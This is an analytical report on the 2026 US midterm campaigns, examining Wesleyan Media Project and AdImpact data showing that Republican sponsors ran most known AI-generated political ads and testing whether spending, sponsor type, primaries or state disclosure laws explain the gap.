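# Republican Dominance of AI-Generated Ads in the 2026 US Midterm Campaigns

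## How campaign ads are bought, and what makes one AI-generated

In the 2026 US midterm campaigns, Republican candidates and their allies ran most of the political ads known to contain material made with generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, video or speech from a short written request. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 such ads by 11 October, three weeks before election day, and that Republican sponsors accounted for 81 percent of the ads and 88 percent of the spending on them. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites a post-election figure from the journalism institute Poynter that put the Republican share of ads at 90 percent.

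The Wesleyan Media Project (Wesleyan), a research group at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, tracks US election advertising and keeps a list of known AI ads. It takes its spending estimates from AdImpact, a commercial firm that estimates what sponsors spend to run political ads. AdImpact monitors advertising in all 210 US television markets, according to the Cook Political Report's *Tracking Issue Trends, Weekly*.

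On 3 November 2026 Americans elected all 435 members of the House of Representatives, 35 of the 100 senators and 36 state governors. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to control the Senate. The president's party usually loses House seats in a midterm. In March a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026) gave Democrats a good chance of winning the House and a smaller chance of winning the Senate. Voters first chose each party's nominees in primaries, and several of the best-known early AI ads came from primaries in which Republicans attacked other Republicans.

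Political advertisers spent $12.06 billion over the two-year cycle, according to Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). It was the first midterm to exceed a presidential cycle in ad spending, according to AdImpact data reported in Greenwood's *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (2026). The $187 million spent on known AI ads was about 1.5 percent of the total.

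### Who pays for an ad

A candidate's own campaign is the most familiar sponsor. In federal races, it pays for ads with donations that the law caps per donor, and the candidate must say in each television or radio ad that he or she approved it.

Party committees are the national and state parties and their campaign arms, such as the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators. They can plan some of their ads with a candidate.

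Outside groups are everyone else who buys election ads. Super PACs may take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions, as long as they do not plan their ads with a candidate or party. Some nonprofits also buy ads, and they do not have to publish their donors' names. The Wesleyan Media Project counted over $2.2 billion in broadcast television ads sponsored by outside groups in 2024, with 12 percent of that coming directly from groups that disclosed no donors.

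Who pays for campaign ads varies widely from race to race. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican nominee, state attorney general Ken Paxton, spent almost nothing on ads between 8 and 27 September and coordinated about $800,000 of spending with his party. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) found that outside groups paid for 82.5 percent of the roughly $112 million spent on the race in those weeks. In Georgia's primaries for governor, candidates paid for nearly all of the $17.7 million in advertising over two weeks in May, and outside groups paid for 0.5 percent (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). A "Republican ad" can therefore be one the candidate approved on the record or one the candidate had no legal say in.

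Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), a compilation of federal election filings, puts spending by outside groups in the 474 House and Senate races at $3.69 billion, more than the $3.33 billion the candidates raised. The groups spent 68 percent of that money opposing candidates rather than supporting them. The share was similar on the Republican side (70 percent) and the Democratic side (65 percent).

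### Where ads run, and the two bills a sponsor pays

Most campaign ad money still goes to television. AdImpact forecast that broadcast stations would take 48 percent of the cycle's political ad spending, about $5.6 billion, and connected television 23 percent, about $2.7 billion, according to TV Technology's *Study*. Connected television, or CTV, covers ads streamed to a television set through a device such as Apple TV, a set-top box, or an app such as YouTube or Hulu on a smart TV. The rest goes to cable, radio, satellite and "digital", which in Wesleyan's tables means Meta, Google, Snapchat and X.

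A sponsor pays once for an ad's script, crew, actors or stock footage, narrator and editing. It then pays for airtime or online placement, and this cost rises each time the ad is shown. Generative AI lowers the cost of making the ad. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, noted when campaigns were first trying the tools that they are inexpensive and require almost no training. But a television station has no reason to charge less for airing an ad because it was made with AI. In an essay on 78 election deepfakes, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University likewise said that AI reduces the cost of creating misinformation but not of distributing it.

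The $137 million in Wesleyan's October count is an estimate of what sponsors spent to run AI ads. It doesn't show what they paid for AI tools or saved on film crews. The average is roughly $620,000 per ad, which buys a lot of airtime. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which the Republican political action committee Citizens for Sanity paid six figures for a campaign against James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. The campaign was built around a fake Talarico singing a 15-second song parody.

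The price of airtime also depends on who is buying. In the last 60 days before a general election, federal law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to the lowest rate that a broadcast station charges for comparable time. Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan Media Project, said that Republicans were paying more per ad in 2026 because they depended more on outside groups. Figures in the project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) are consistent with his explanation. In the two weeks to 11 October, Senate advertising for Republicans cost 36 percent more than advertising for Democrats ($267 million against $196 million) but included only 20 percent more broadcast spots. The comparison is rough because the spending figures cover every medium, while the spot counts cover only broadcast.

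A party's share of AI ads can differ widely from its share of AI ad spending. Suppose one sponsor spends $2 million running a single AI ad, while a rival makes four AI ads and spends $10,000 running each. The rival has 80 percent of the ads but about 2 percent of the spending. Cheap production makes it easier to make many ads, but showing them to many viewers still takes money.

### From a handshake to a deepfake

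The simplest use of AI is to replace stock footage, the library clips that ad-makers license for generic moments. Rogelberg gives the example of a handshake. Viewers learn nothing false from such a clip and probably don't notice that it is AI-generated.

AI can also produce scenes that nobody could have filmed. Brad Raffensperger, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, used it to show his primary opponents shooting guns wildly into the air and fighting each other with pugil sticks, which are padded poles used in military training (Axios, *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*, 2026).

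A cloned voice is a synthetic copy of a particular person's voice. In Massachusetts, a radio ad for Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican candidate for governor, imitated Maura Healey, the Democratic governor. The case appears in Political Bytes' *AI-Generated Political Ads Raise Disclosure Concerns Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026), a machine-written summary of an NBC News review.

A deepfake is AI-made video or audio that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. For example, an ad in the Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th congressional district showed the incumbent, Thomas Massie, checking into a hotel and holding hands with two progressive Democrats, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar.

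These categories overlap. A cloned voice is an audio deepfake if the person never spoke the words. Raffensperger's opponents are real people who never fought with pugil sticks, so his scene is also a deepfake under a strict reading of the definition. It differs from the Massie ad in how likely viewers are to believe it, which is a judgment about viewers.

### Why "AI ad" has no sharp edge

A political ad can be called an AI ad if generative AI produced or altered at least some of its pictures, video or voices. An ad about AI policy that a crew shot with a camera doesn't count by this definition. Wesleyan's criterion, "generated or enhanced through the use of AI tools", is about as broad.

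A broad definition of an AI-generated ad covers very different ads. Burt Jones, another Republican running for governor of Georgia, released an ad that was entirely AI-generated. Harry Dunn, a Democrat running for Congress in Maryland, released one with a single brief shot of AI-generated men in suits throwing golden basketballs at a carnival game. Jasmine Crockett, who sought the Democratic Senate nomination in Texas, used AI to make a crowd in her ad look larger. Each counts as one AI ad, and when a tally includes it, the whole cost of running it goes into the AI total, even if parts of it were filmed with a camera.

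Some uses of AI in campaign ads are invisible to viewers. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) notes that campaign professionals use AI to draft scripts, cut voiceovers and analyse data. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 83 percent of respondents said they used AI tools for work at least weekly. If help with the script were enough, "AI ad" might describe most of the ads on the air. Limiting the term to ads with AI-generated pictures, video or voices avoids that problem, but some of those uses are invisible too. Michael Franz, another of Wesleyan's directors, said that his group catches the obvious deepfakes and misses less obvious uses. No federal rule requires labels, and state rules vary. Any count of AI ads therefore includes only the detectable ones, and if one party favoured conspicuous fakes while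 the other used AI mainly to tidy up footage, the count would exaggerate the difference between them.

It is harder still to judge whether an ad is *deceptive*. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a fabricated video of Talarico reading out his real old social media posts. Paxton's campaign later ran an ad in which a synthetic Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis. Journalists disagreed about what it contained. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, says it quotes remarks Talarico did make and puts them in an unbelievable setting; Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) says it altered some of his wording; Rogelberg calls it a fabricated monologue. Many states treat clear satire more leniently than potentially deceptive fakes, which gives sponsors a reason to argue that their ads are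 satire. When New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad from the Republican campaign for governor, the candidate replied that it was satire.

The word "ad" is just as loosely defined. Crockett also posted an AI video of herself, Donald Trump and others as babies on social media. Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, became well known partly through cartoonish AI videos of himself and his opponents. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points out that fans made many of these videos and Pratt only shared them. Wesleyan counts ads on broadcast television, CTV and digital platforms and estimates the spending on them, so a clip that millions of people watch for free may add nothing to the dollar total.

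### From 2023 to autumn 2026

Wesleyan identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the whole 2024 cycle, including the presidential race. Similarly, Steve Lavin, a Wisconsin official, told PBS Wisconsin that he had not yet seen or heard an ad with the AI disclaimer that a new state law required. Wesleyan probably searched less thoroughly in 2024 than it did later, since in May 2026 it described its tracking of AI ads as a new line of analysis. But that can't explain much of the growth. Even if Wesleyan had missed 99% of the spending in 2024, the true total would have been under $5 million, less than a twentieth of the October 2026 figure.

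The parties had begun experimenting earlier. In April 2023, after President Joe Biden announced his bid for re-election, the Republican National Committee released an AI-generated ad set in a dystopian future. Michelle Nelson, an advertising professor, cited it in an interview with Yoksoulian, *How will generative artificial intelligence affect political advertising in 2024?* In 2025 Andrew Cuomo, a former Democratic governor running for mayor of New York as an independent, drew wide criticism for AI ads about Zohran Mamdani, who won. That November Mike Collins, a Republican congressman seeking a Senate seat in Georgia, released a deepfake of the Democratic incumbent, Jon Ossoff, which Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) covered. By February 2026 candidates in the Texas primaries were using AI to mock their opponents, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. One Paxton ad made extensive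 use of a fake Senator John Cornyn dancing happily, according to KEYT, a California television station. The pace picked up in spring. Of the 33 ads in Wesleyan's first tally, published on 28 May, 20 had premiered since the beginning of April. By late October, Ridout told Dale Leal, his group was adding newly identified AI ads to its database "virtually every day".

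## What the Wesleyan and AdImpact counts found

Wesleyan published three counts of AI ads before the election. Republican sponsors accounted for 70 percent of the ads in May, 80 percent in September and 81 percent in October. AdImpact put the Republican share lower, at about two-thirds. Wesleyan acknowledges that its list is incomplete, and some of the ads it misses are surely Democratic. But the Republican lead would disappear only if Wesleyan were missing other sponsors' ads far more often than Republican ones.

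### How Wesleyan builds its list

The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) describes four ways for an ad to get onto the list:

- A journalist reports that the ad contains AI material.
- The ad carries an AI disclaimer, a notice that the sponsor used AI to make it.
- AdImpact reports that the ad contains AI-generated or AI-enhanced material.
- One of Wesleyan's coders, who watch ads and record what is in them, suspects AI, and the project's team confirms it.

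Wesleyan then counts an ad as Republican if its sponsor is a Republican candidate or a group on the Republican side, and it classifies Democratic ads the same way. Most of the remaining ads are about issues or support independent candidates.

These methods find some ads more easily than others. A disclaimer reveals even the subtlest use of AI, but only if the sponsor includes one. Journalists tend to write about ads that are striking or controversial. Coders can only flag what looks artificial to them, so they may miss convincing AI content or mistake heavy conventional effects for AI. The team didn't explain in its September release how it confirms a coder's suspicion.

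The Wesleyan Media Project also searched more widely as the year went on, which accounts for some of the growth in its list. In May it had only just begun its coder review and had not caught up with recent ads. It followed the news and searched for disclaimers, but otherwise watched mainly for deepfakes. By September it was also watching for other AI visuals.

The Wesleyan and AdImpact counts are not independent, because Wesleyan uses AdImpact's reports to help compile its list and takes all its spending estimates from AdImpact. If AdImpact overestimated what outside groups pay for airtime, for example, Wesleyan would overstate the spending of whichever party relied on those groups more. Agreement between their spending figures would therefore be weak evidence that the figures are accurate.

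### Growth from May to October

The table combines the May and September releases with the October figures that Rogelberg and Greenwood reported. The October count covers ads through 11 October. By then, AI ads had run in 34 states.

| | 28 May | 4 September | 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ads identified | 33 | 164 | 220 |
| Estimated spending on them | $19.7 million | just under $80 million | $137 million |
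| Republican share of ads | 70% | 80% | 81% |
| Republican share of spending | not reported | 83% | 88% |
| Democratic share of ads | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Democratic share of spending | not reported | 14% | 12% at most |
| Ads with an AI disclaimer | 48% | 31% | 27% |

Both the number of ads and the spending on them grew roughly sevenfold in under five months, but spending sped up much more. Wesleyan's totals rose by about nine ads and $4 million a week in the 14 weeks between the May and September releases, then by about 11 ads and $11 million a week in the five weeks from the September release to 11 October.

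The election calendar may explain most of that, because campaigns buy far more airtime after Labor Day, the early-September holiday that traditionally opens the autumn campaign. Ad spending in Senate races alone approached $500 million between 8 and 27 September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). A sponsor who keeps running an ad from July also adds to the October total without making a new one.

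*We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) appeared in Salon on 6 October, nine days before Wesleyan published the count of 220 ads and $137 million. Sponsors could not have added 50 ads and $57 million in nine days at close to their earlier pace. Despite its October date, the article almost certainly used figures close to the September count.

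The Republican share of ads rose ten percentage points between May and September, but the May figure rests on only 33 ads. If three more of them had been Republican, the May share would have been 79 percent instead of 70. The later figures are much less sensitive to single ads. The percentages work out to about 23 Republican and 6 Democratic ads in May, 131 and 18 in September, and 178 and 26 in October. Democrats also used AI more as the year went on, adding about 20 ads after May, while Republicans added about 155.

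Spending on AI ads became lopsided later than the number of ads did. In September, average spending per AI ad was about $620,000 for Democrats and $510,000 for Republicans. By October, the Republican average was about $680,000, and the Democratic average was at most about $630,000. Republican spending on AI ads rose by roughly $54 million between the two counts, while spending by everyone else rose by about $3 million. The figures don't show how much of the Republican increase came from new ads and how much from running old ones more often.

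### Poynter's 90 percent

The post-election total of $187 million comes from a report by Loreben Tuquero of Poynter. Deck summarises the report and says the total is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That multiple fits Wesleyan's estimate for 2024, so the $187 million is probably an update of Wesleyan's count.

Deck reports that Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 percent of the ads, but that figure is much more likely to be their share of the spending. Wesleyan's October list contained about 42 ads that were not Republican, which would be a tenth of the list only if it grew to about 420 ads. Wesleyan would have had to add 200 Republican ads in about a month, and none from Democrats or independents, when it had been adding about 11 ads a week from all sponsors.

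The 90 percent figure fits the earlier data if it is a share of spending. Republican sponsors' spending would have risen from about $121 million on 11 October to $168 million of the $187 million total. Everyone else's would have risen from about $16 million to $19 million, continuing the pattern of the previous five weeks. If that reading is right, the 90 percent is comparable to October's 88 percent, and the Republican share of ads probably stayed close to 80 percent.

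### AI disclaimers

The proportion of AI ads with a disclaimer fell from nearly half in May (16 of 33) to just under a third in September (51 of 164) and just over a quarter in October (about 59 of 220). Of the 56 ads that Wesleyan added between September and October, only about eight had a disclaimer.

Wesleyan's methods would have lowered the share of AI ads with disclaimers even if sponsors had remained just as willing to disclose their use of AI. In May, searching for disclaimers was one of Wesleyan's main ways of finding AI ads, and its coders had barely started looking for unlabelled ones. As the coders caught up, they would have added more ads without disclaimers. The counts therefore don't show whether sponsors became less willing to disclose.

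The true disclosure rate is probably below 27 percent, because an ad with a disclaimer is easier to find than one without. For example, if Wesleyan had found every labelled ad but missed 100 unlabelled ones, the true rate would be 18 percent.

In the September release, ads without a disclaimer made up 69 percent of the list but 78 percent of the spending. Sponsors spent an average of about $550,000 to run an unlabelled ad and $345,000 to run a labelled one. Perhaps the biggest spenders were less inclined to add labels, or bought more time in states that didn't require them. Wesleyan may also be more likely to find an unlabelled ad that runs often, since more journalists and coders see it, in which case many of the ads it misses are cheap ones.

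### Why AdImpact's share could be lower

AdImpact's figure of two-thirds is about 14 percentage points below Wesleyan's October share of ads. It is unclear which months AdImpact's figure covers and whether it measures distinct ads, airings or dollars. Several differences between the counts could explain the gap, but there is no direct evidence for any of them.

Timing could explain the entire difference between the Wesleyan and AdImpact figures. Wesleyan's 70 percent in May represents 23 of 33 ads, and 22 would have been exactly two-thirds. If AdImpact's two-thirds figure comes from the spring, the two organisations agreed to within about one ad.

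A difference in units is a poor explanation for the gap between 81 and 88 percent. In Wesleyan's counts, the Republican share of spending is higher than the Republican share of ads, so a figure in dollars should be above 81 percent. The Wesleyan Media Project's October Senate figures suggest that Republicans paid about 14 percent more than Democrats per broadcast spot. At that difference, counting airings instead of dollars would lower the Republican share only from 88 percent to about 87 percent.

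The organisations might also sort sponsors differently. Wesleyan counts pro-Republican groups as Republican. A company that put some conservative groups in a separate category would report a lower share. It would have to move about 31 of the 178 Republican ads on Wesleyan's October list to bring the share down to two-thirds. Leaving out the independents and issue groups would instead raise the Republican share to about 87 percent.

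Finally, the two lists may contain different ads. Suppose both organisations used the same period and definition, and Wesleyan included every ad that AdImpact had flagged. Wesleyan listed 42 non-Republican ads, so if a third of AdImpact's ads were non-Republican, AdImpact could have listed at most 126 ads. At that maximum, the other 94 ads on Wesleyan's list would all be Republican. If AdImpact had listed 100 ads, about 93 percent of Wesleyan's other 120 ads would be Republican.

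That would be worrying, because it would suggest that journalists and coders notice Republican AI ads more readily than Democratic ones. It would also be consistent with AdImpact missing many Republican ads. Comparing the two lists ad by ad would settle the question. Until someone does, timing seems the simplest explanation, and the two-thirds figure is not good evidence that Wesleyan's later counts are wrong.

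### How many missed ads would change the result

In October about 178 of Wesleyan's 220 ads were Republican and 42 were not. Suppose Wesleyan had found every Republican AI ad and had missed only ads from other sponsors. If *m* is the number of missed ads, the true Republican share is

178 / (220 + *m*).

The Republican share would fall to two-thirds if Wesleyan had missed 47 non-Republican ads, which is more than it found, and to one half if it had missed 136, which is over three times as many as it found. Wesleyan found 26 Democratic ads and would have had to miss another 152 for Democrats alone to have made as many AI ads as Republicans.

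These numbers are minimums, because Wesleyan surely missed some Republican ads too. The table shows how they change if Wesleyan found only 80 or 50 percent of the Republican ads.

| Proportion of Republican AI ads that Wesleyan found | True number of Republican AI ads | Missed non-Republican ads needed for a two-thirds share | Missed non-Republican ads needed for a half share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 178 | 47 | 136 |
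| 80% | 223 | 69 | 181 |
| 50% | 356 | 136 | 314 |

The ads Wesleyan missed would change the 81 percent Republican share only if it detected Republican and non-Republican AI ads at different rates. For the true share to be two-thirds, Wesleyan must have been less than half as likely to find a non-Republican AI ad as a Republican one, and for the true share to be half, it must have been less than a quarter as likely.

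Adding $44 million of missed non-Republican spending would lower the Republican share of spending to two-thirds, and adding $104 million would lower it to half. The non-Republican ads on the October list cost an average of about $390,000 each to run, so $44 million would pay for about 112 ads. Adding 47 missed ads at that average cost would lower the Republican share of ads to two-thirds, but the Republican share of spending only to about 78 percent.

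That average could mislead, because an ad's whole cost counts toward the AI total even if only one shot is AI-generated. Four or five mostly filmed Democratic ads costing $10 million each would be enough to reach two-thirds.

### Whether the missed ads are mostly Democratic

The Wesleyan Media Project detects conspicuous deepfakes more reliably than subtle uses of AI. Franz's example of an easily caught fake was an ad from Maine's race for governor, in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash.

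The bias affects the comparison between parties only if Democrats relied on inconspicuous uses of AI more than Republicans did. Some Democratic ads did use AI this way, such as Harry Dunn's, which had a single AI-generated shot. But a few examples can't establish how often each party did so, and the limited evidence on adoption points toward Republicans instead.

In April, for instance, Axios reported that Republican strategists were using AI to simulate voters' attitudes to events such as the Iran war and to scan social media for shifts in opinion. Democratic operatives had been much slower to adopt it, and with few exceptions the party wasn't using AI in its ads. The consultants' survey that Greenwood cites also found that more Republicans than Democrats used AI daily. Neither finding measures the use of AI-generated pictures or voices in ads, and a consultant who uses AI to draft emails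 may still hire a film crew. But people who use AI every day are the most likely to use it when they need a background shot. If so, Wesleyan also missed many Republican ads in which the AI was hard to notice.

Wesleyan's change in methods offers another test of whether quiet uses were mainly Democratic. If they were, the Democratic share should have risen when Wesleyan began looking for AI visuals other than deepfakes, but it fell from 18 to 11 percent of ads between May and September. I put limited weight on this because the May count was small and the campaigns changed in the meantime. Republicans may have increased their AI ads enough over the summer to outweigh any quiet Democratic ones the coders found.

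The ads with disclaimers would give a cleaner comparison, because a label reveals subtle uses of AI as readily as obvious ones. If Democrats sponsored a much larger share of the labelled ads than of the unlabelled ones, that would suggest Wesleyan was overlooking Democratic ads that used AI subtly. The test would still be imperfect, because the parties may differ in how often they label their ads and how much they advertise in states that require labels.

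The Republican lead in conspicuous deepfakes is hard to doubt, because opponents and journalists have every reason to draw attention to them. Since few Democrats were making deepfakes, a Democratic one that ran widely would have been at least as newsworthy as a Republican one. It is not plausible that Wesleyan missed more than a hundred Democratic deepfakes.

The Republican share of *all* AI ads is much less certain, because both parties may commonly use AI in ways that go undetected. Republicans accounted for about 58 percent of the party spending on Senate ads in the two weeks to 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. If spending on undetected AI ads split the same way, about $325 million of it would lower the Republican share of AI ad spending from 88 percent to two-thirds. That is more than twice the $137 million that Wesleyan found, but less than 3 percent of what political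 advertisers spent over the whole cycle. An undercount of that size is possible, because nobody has measured how many ordinary-looking ads contain a few seconds of AI footage. Republicans would still be ahead, and most viewers would not have known that the additional ads were made with AI.

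## Whether money, sponsors, primaries or state law account for the gap

Republicans could have led in AI ads without being more eager than Democrats to use AI. They may have bought more advertising of every kind, relied more on the sponsors most inclined to use AI, or competed in more of the primaries where AI ads first spread. State laws may also have restricted one party more than the other.

### Total ad spending

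A party that buys more ads will probably buy more AI ads too. Republicans outspent Democrats on Senate advertising by about 1.4 to 1 in the two weeks to 11 October, but their lead in AI ad spending was about 6 to 1 in the September count by the Wesleyan Media Project (2026).

That comparison is loose. The AI figure covers primaries and races for many offices from the start of the cycle to early September. The Senate figure covers one kind of race in two autumn weeks, when Republican groups were spending heavily. The balance could look very different a few months earlier. Between the Texas runoff in late May and early September, Talarico's side spent nearly $30 million on ads and groups backing Paxton spent less than $3 million, according to Fortune (2026). Citizens for Sanity released its singing Talarico deepfake during that period.

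AdImpact's totals for the whole cycle are a better match because they include the primaries and every type of race. They show Republicans only slightly ahead, $5.51 billion to $5.11 billion. Greenwood notes that this was the first Republican lead of the decade. Keys (2026), in *Kinetiq*, gives similar figures from another ad-tracking firm for the general election alone.

| Spending measured | Republican | Democratic | Ratio |
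|---|---|---|---|
| Senate ads, 28 September to 11 October | $267 million | $196 million | 1.4 to 1 |
| General-election ads (Kinetiq) | $2.95 billion | $2.59 billion | 1.1 to 1 |
| All ads, whole cycle (AdImpact) | $5.51 billion | $5.11 billion | 1.1 to 1 |
| Known AI ads, September count | $66 million | $11 million | 5.9 to 1 |
| Known AI ads, October count | $121 million | $16 million at most | at least 7.3 to 1 |

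The two parties had spent $78 million on AI ads by September, and Republicans paid for $66 million of it. If both parties had put the same share of their ad money into AI ads, Republicans would have paid for about $40 million (52 percent) based on the whole-cycle figures, or about $45 million based on the Senate figures.

The post-election total covers almost the same period as AdImpact's cycle-wide figures. If Poynter's 90 percent is a share of spending, as seems likely, Republicans spent about $168 million on known AI ads, or 3 percent of their ad spending. Everyone else spent about $19 million. Even if all of that was Democratic money, Democrats put less than 0.4 percent of their ad spending into AI ads, about an eighth of the Republican rate.

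The gap in AI spending also didn't shrink when the gap in total spending did. The Republican lead in Senate advertising fell from $113 million in the second half of September to about $70 million in the following two weeks. The Democratic share of spending across Ohio, Texas, Michigan, Iowa and Maine then rose from about 40 percent in early October to 45 percent in late October, judging by state figures in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Yet the post-election total suggests that Republicans added about $47 million of AI ad spending after 11 October, and everyone else about $3 million. Wesleyan may have found some of those ads late, so some of the $47 million may have been spent earlier.

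If anything, the savings on actors and film crews should have appealed most to the side that had less to spend.

### Candidates, party committees and outside groups

Outside groups supplied $3.25 billion, or 59 percent, of Republican ad spending, according to Greenwood. Democrats relied more on candidates' own campaigns. In September Ridout called this reliance their "one upside" in the Senate races where Republicans were outspending them, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) reported.

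There are reasons to expect groups to use AI more than candidates do. No candidate has to approve a group's ad on the record, so a tasteless fake is less of a risk to the candidate it supports. Groups also spend most of their money on attacks, and the Washington Examiner wrote in June that campaigns were using AI almost exclusively in attack ads. But the focus on attacks can't by itself explain the gap between the parties, because Democratic groups focused on attacks nearly as much as Republican groups did.

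Wesleyan's September release doesn't break down the AI ads by sponsor, which would be the most direct test. Journalists described AI ads from candidates' own campaigns (Paxton, Raffensperger and Jones), a party committee (the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which made one of the Talarico deepfakes) and an outside group (Citizens for Sanity). These examples can't establish what share of the ads came from each kind of sponsor.

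The largest gap that sponsor type could produce can still be calculated. The table uses the Wesleyan Media Project's figures for four of the most expensive Senate races between 28 September and 11 October. "Others" covers spending by outside groups and party committees, including party spending that a candidate helped to plan. The figures for "Others" are estimates based on each side's share of the total.

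| Senate race | Democratic candidate | Others for the Democrat | Republican candidate | Others for the Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | $6.9 million | $31.2 million | $0.01 million | $62.1 million |
| Texas | $16.6 million | $9.4 million | $0.7 million | $69.6 million |
| Michigan | $6.1 million | $18.2 million | $0.7 million | $24.6 million |
| Iowa | $4.1 million | $19.6 million | $2.5 million | $15.6 million |
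| All four | $33.7 million | $78.4 million | $3.9 million | $171.9 million |

Candidates paid for 30 percent of the Democratic advertising in these races and 2 percent of the Republican advertising. If candidates never used AI, and all other sponsors put the same share of their money into AI ads regardless of party, Republicans would have outspent Democrats on AI ads by 2.2 to 1 ($171.9 million to $78.4 million). That ratio is the maximum for these races, because Democratic candidates spent far more than Republican ones, so any AI ads from candidates would lower it.

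The 2.2 to 1 ratio already includes the Republican advantage in total spending, and it is still far below the 6 to 1 in Wesleyan's September count. These four races may not be typical, but the cycle-wide figures support the same conclusion. If outside groups had paid for every AI ad, and both parties' groups had used AI at the same rate, a 6 to 1 gap would mean that Democratic groups spent only about $550 million on all their ads, or 11 percent of Democratic ad spending. In the four Senate races, sponsors other than candidates paid for 70 percent.

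Republicans also used AI in races where outside groups spent little. By mid-May, outside groups had supplied $314 million of the $508 million spent on Senate ads, while much of the money in governors' races came from candidates, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Nearly 30 percent of ad spending to-date is via streaming*. Jones and Raffensperger ran their AI ads in the Georgia governor's race, which candidates financed almost entirely themselves.

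In the summer of 2026 the Supreme Court blurred the line between candidates and parties by striking down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. A candidate could therefore help plan an AI ad that the party largely paid for, as Paxton did with some of his advertising in September. Spending by Republican candidates and coordinated spending by their party together rose to $2.26 billion, about 40 percent more than in 2024.

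A few enthusiastic sponsors, of any type, might account for much of the Republican lead. The Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, had committed $51 million to advertising in Michigan alone by early September, Fortune reported. A group that size could add tens of millions of dollars to the AI total by using AI material in a few heavily aired ads. Other sponsors spent very little. An EconoTimes (2026) article on AI-assisted political ads cites a federal filing that lists $92,187.50 spent against Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan.

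Between the September and October counts, Republican spending on AI ads also grew much faster than the number of ads. Some sponsors must have bought a lot of airtime for individual ads, so the spending may well be concentrated.

But a handful of sponsors could explain the Republican lead only if the party's AI ads were extremely concentrated among them. For the parties' remaining AI spending to be about as even as their total spending, those sponsors would have to account for about $103 million of the $121 million that Republicans had spent on AI ads by 11 October, and for some 150 of their 178 ads. The ads had run in 34 states by then, so no single race could account for most of them.

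### Republican primaries

Wesleyan published its first count midway through the primary season, when Republicans such as Paxton and Raffensperger were using AI ads against other Republicans. In Kentucky's 4th district, deepfake ads targeted both Thomas Massie and his challenger, Ed Gallrein, according to a Louisville Public Media report that PolitiFact cites. The Obama deepfake in Maine also targeted a Republican.

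Some of these contests were expensive. The Wesleyan Media Project reported in May that sponsors spent $33 million on the primary in Kentucky's 4th district, which Massie lost, and that the two parties' Senate primaries in Texas cost more than $164 million. Republican advertisers dominated early spending in the Texas and Kentucky Senate races, according to the Washington Examiner's *The 2026 campaign ad spending arms race is already underway*.

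Democrats had costly primaries too. By late May, spending on the California governor's race had reached $283 million, more than twice the total in Georgia. Tom Steyer, a Democrat, had spent almost $30 million of that in two weeks. If expensive primaries were enough to produce many AI ads, the first count should have included more than about six Democratic ones.

It is unclear how many of the roughly 23 Republican ads in the May count attacked fellow Republicans. If *x* is that number, leaving those ads out would change the Republican share to

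(23 − *x*) / (33 − *x*).

If seven of the 23 Republican ads were attacks on other Republicans, excluding them would lower the Republican share from 70 to 62 percent. Excluding 13 would lower it to half, but Republican ads would still outnumber Democratic ones ten to six. Republicans would lose their lead over Democrats only if at least 17 of their ads were attacks on other Republicans. This calculation favors the primary explanation, because it still counts any ads that Democrats made for their own primaries.

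The later counts are stronger evidence against primaries as the cause. If primaries had created the gap, it should have narrowed once the parties began campaigning against each other. But about 155 of the 187 ads that Wesleyan added after May, or 83 percent, were Republican. Of the 56 added between early September and mid-October, about 47 were Republican and eight were Democratic. Some of the additions may have been older primary ads that Wesleyan's coders found late, but most of the autumn additions probably were not, since sponsors were buying so much general-election advertising by then.

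Primaries could still have had an indirect effect. A campaign that tried AI against a fellow Republican in February already had the tools, and perhaps a consultant who knew how to use them, when it turned to a Democrat in the summer. Paxton's campaign did this. But a primary only gives a campaign the chance to practise, and most Democratic campaigns in contested primaries had that chance too.

### Federal law, state law and the courts

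No federal law required political ads to disclose AI in 2026. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasters, proposed a disclosure rule for radio and television ads but did not adopt it. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, declined the same year to write a rule for AI. It said an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban mainly stops a candidate from pretending to speak for an opponent's campaign, and it doesn't stop an outside group from showing an opponent in an invented scene. Some campaigns disclosed their use of AI voluntarily, and Democrats wanted to make disclosure mandatory if they won control of Congress, Axios reported in June.

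By the end of 2025, about 28 states had laws on AI or deepfakes in election messages. Most of these laws allow a deepfake if it carries a disclaimer, and many apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election. A few states ban some deepfakes outright. Franz and Ridout blamed this patchwork of laws for the many AI ads that ran without a disclaimer.

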